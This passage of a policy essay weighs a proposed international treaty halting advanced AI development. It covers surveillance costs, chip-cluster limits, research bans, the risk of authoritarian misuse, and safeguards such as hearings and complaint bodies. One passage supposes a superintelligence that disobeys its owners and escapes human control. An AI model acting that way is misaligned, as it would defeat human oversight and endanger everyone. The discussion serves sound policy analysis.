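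In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how much control the world might need if some discovery let a single person destroy a city, or civilisation. He called the possibility of such discoveries the vulnerable world hypothesis. Governments would need policing good enough to stop almost every attempt, and strong global governance to make sure that no state neglected it. To illustrate, he imagined everyone wearing a device whose cameras and microphones fed an AI system that looked for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A state that refused because its constitution protected privacy would endanger everyone else, so other states would have grounds for complaint.

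Bostrom was working out what the vulnerable world hypothesis would imply, and he warned that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that criticises Bostrom's argument, objected that it treats him as an advocate of positions he merely analyses. The reader also noted that better vaccines or protective equipment could counter a biological threat. Scher and colleagues consider a similar approach for AI, strengthening society's defences instead of restricting development, but they expect at least one dangerous technology to arrive before a defence against it is ready.

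The coalition draft needs nothing like Bostrom's wearable cameras as long as dangerous AI requires large clusters. But if better methods let people train it at home, governments would have to choose between watching private computers and giving up enforcement. Scher and colleagues defend the research ban partly for this reason. They think monitoring consumer computers might not be possible and would certainly not be morally desirable, so they would restrict a fairly small number of researchers to leave everyone else's computers alone.

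The draft could also make a few states dominant for a long time. It has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. Transfers of chip-making equipment need the consent of the whole executive council even when both parties to the sale belong to the treaty, so Brazil or India could not import the machines for an AI chip industry if the United States or China objected. The council may also cap the world's production of AI chips. Members could not supply AI chips to states outside the treaty unless the technical body overcame a presumption against the sale. These rules would make it harder for a state to prepare to break out, but they would also preserve the lead of those already ahead.

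### The reply and what it depends on

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the central control of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A treaty would give the world time to build institutions that could handle such power. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. To limit the new powers, they suggest multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency.

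Their comparison can be put in rough numbers. Let *b* be the chance that, without a treaty, somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and *g* the chance that the owners then use it to seize power permanently. Let *r* be the share of this danger that a treaty would remove, and *t* the chance that the treaty's own powers lead to an equally lasting tyranny. The treaty lowers the overall risk of lasting tyranny only if

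*t* < *r* × *b* × *g*.

If *b* is 50 per cent, *g* is 30 per cent and *r* is 80 per cent, the treaty is safer as long as *t* is below 12 per cent. Lowering *b* to 5 per cent lowers that limit to 1.2 per cent. So a person who doubts that anyone will build superintelligence soon should find the reply unconvincing, however much they dislike powerful AI companies.

The reply is also weaker if Scher and colleagues are right about their main concern, that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody builds one, but only a one in ten chance that it would obey its owners. Then *b* is 9 per cent and the limit for *t* is about 2 per cent. If the machine doesn't obey, it escapes human control, which is a strong reason for a treaty but a separate danger from human tyranny. On those assumptions, supporters would do better to argue that avoiding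 extinction justifies the risk of authoritarianism than to claim that the treaty reduces that risk.

This calculation leaves out ordinary abuse, which would be much more common but much less severe than permanent tyranny. It also leaves out what governments do with AI that already exists. The coalition draft allows people to keep using current models, so a security service could run one on its new register of researchers without breaking any limit on training.

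The proposed safeguards might not bind a government that wanted to get round them. Multilateral control works well for decisions that need several states, such as approving a challenge inspection, but a state doesn't need another's consent to arrest its own citizen. Narrow authority depends on domestic law, which a government with a secure majority can rewrite. Transparency helps only if somebody publishes the information, and under Article IX findings about researchers go to the executive council in reports that keep as much sensitive information as possible confidential.

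In China, where courts work under the Communist Party's leadership, the government can already silence a researcher. The treaty would mainly give it a better excuse and some foreign help in identifying people. The new powers would change more in a country with independent courts and a free press, but people there could also resist their misuse. The danger may be greatest in countries in between, where courts still sometimes rule against the government but might stop if the government cited a treaty obligation.

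### How far written limits would help

The coalition draft protects ordinary people most clearly by exempting small clusters. Anyone may keep chips with a combined capacity of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own more. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly to spare hobbyists and partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the draft's threshold for banned training runs.

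But the exemption doesn't fully protect small owners from the government. Members must make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of AI chips to prevent anyone from secretly assembling a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring sales of more than one H100's worth of chips, so a government could learn who bought as few as two H100s. The exemption also doesn't affect the research ban, which a person can break using only a laptop or by giving a lecture.

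The limit of 16 H100s may not last, either. Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight. The computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and if the limit had to keep pace, it would shrink to about a fifth of an H100 in four years. The treaty would then cover good gaming computers, assuming they have a fifth of an H100's capacity. If the research ban slowed progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, the limit would take about 17 years to fall that far. The treaty could set a floor in its main text, such as the capacity of one H100, that neither the director-general nor the technical staff could lower. If training below the floor became dangerous, states would have to amend the treaty openly before their police could search people's homes for computers.

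Confining the controls to specialised AI chips, as Aarne and Petrie recommend for flexHEG devices, would offer similar protection. They accept that malicious people could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing, because this would be unlikely to prevent effective control of the most powerful models. The coalition draft defines AI chips more broadly. Its definition may include hardware designed for other purposes that people can effectively adapt, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear dividing line. A government would find it harder to stretch a public list of chip models than a general definition, although somebody would have to update the list often.

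Narrowing the research ban is more difficult, because an idea can matter as much as an experiment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. A treaty that prohibited only large experiments and the release of working code would protect most teachers and critics, but it would also have let the transformer's inventors publish their idea. States could still safely exempt anything already public, and evidence about how governments use AI, provided it doesn't reveal a restricted method. Each item on the banned list could also expire after two years unless the technical body renewed it with published reasons.

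Courts can enforce such limits, but often slowly. In the 1990s, United States export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed a licence to publish a program he had written. He sued in 1995. Four years later a panel of appeal judges found that the rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court then withdrew that opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. A researcher with an article about next month's election can't wait that long. Neither draft's version of Article IX requires a court hearing. The treaty could require one within ten days, with technical advisers whom the agency didn't choose, and let the order lapse if no hearing takes place.

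A treaty could also forbid governments to use its powers for other purposes. The coalition draft bars members from using attacks on forbidden AI projects as a pretext for regime change or seizing territory, but it has no similar rule for what governments do at home. Even a general ban on misuse would be easy to evade, since the interior ministry in the example would call the critic's article restricted research rather than admit that it wanted to silence her.

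Specific duties would be harder to evade than general ones. The treaty could prohibit agencies from sharing the register of researchers with tax, immigration or ordinary police authorities, and require a log of everyone who consults it. It could also bar prosecutors from using evidence from chip inspections except in cases involving treaty violations or a short list of serious crimes. An investigator could then establish a breach from the records without proving a minister's intent.

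### Who would notice, and who would object

Under the coalition draft, only member states can open a dispute, and most would have little to gain from defending another country's citizens. A government that complained about the researcher's treatment might lose the accused state's cooperation on inspections or face questions about its own conduct. The United States and China would be the best informed, since both receive everything the technical body learns, but each might welcome seeing its rival's scientists silenced or looking for work abroad. If both were suppressing their own critics, neither would want the council to discuss it.

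Interpol's experience suggests that states can't be relied on to stop one another from misusing shared powers. Interpol circulates police requests among 196 countries, and its constitution forbids political activities, yet governments have repeatedly used its alerts to pursue dissidents and journalists abroad. An independent commission hears complaints from the people concerned and can order Interpol to delete an alert. This remedy doesn't depend on any government's goodwill, but it often comes late because many people learn of an alert only when a border guard stops them.

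An AI treaty could copy the commission and try to shorten the delay. It could require each national agency to tell a person within a year that it had monitored her or restricted her work, unless a judge approved a longer delay. Her complaint should go directly to the treaty's review body, not through her government. The whistleblower channels could also accept reports of political misuse, since an official inside the agency may know why it singled out a researcher long before she does.

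Statistics could reveal abuses that nobody reports. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 registered researchers, and in one year the first punishes three of them and the second punishes 60. Like uneven inspection counts, this difference would not prove abuse, but it would justify asking for a sample of case files. Independent reviewers could read the files with the dangerous technical details removed. The treaty would have to require each government to publish its figures and open the sample automatically, because members could protect one another if they had to vote on it.
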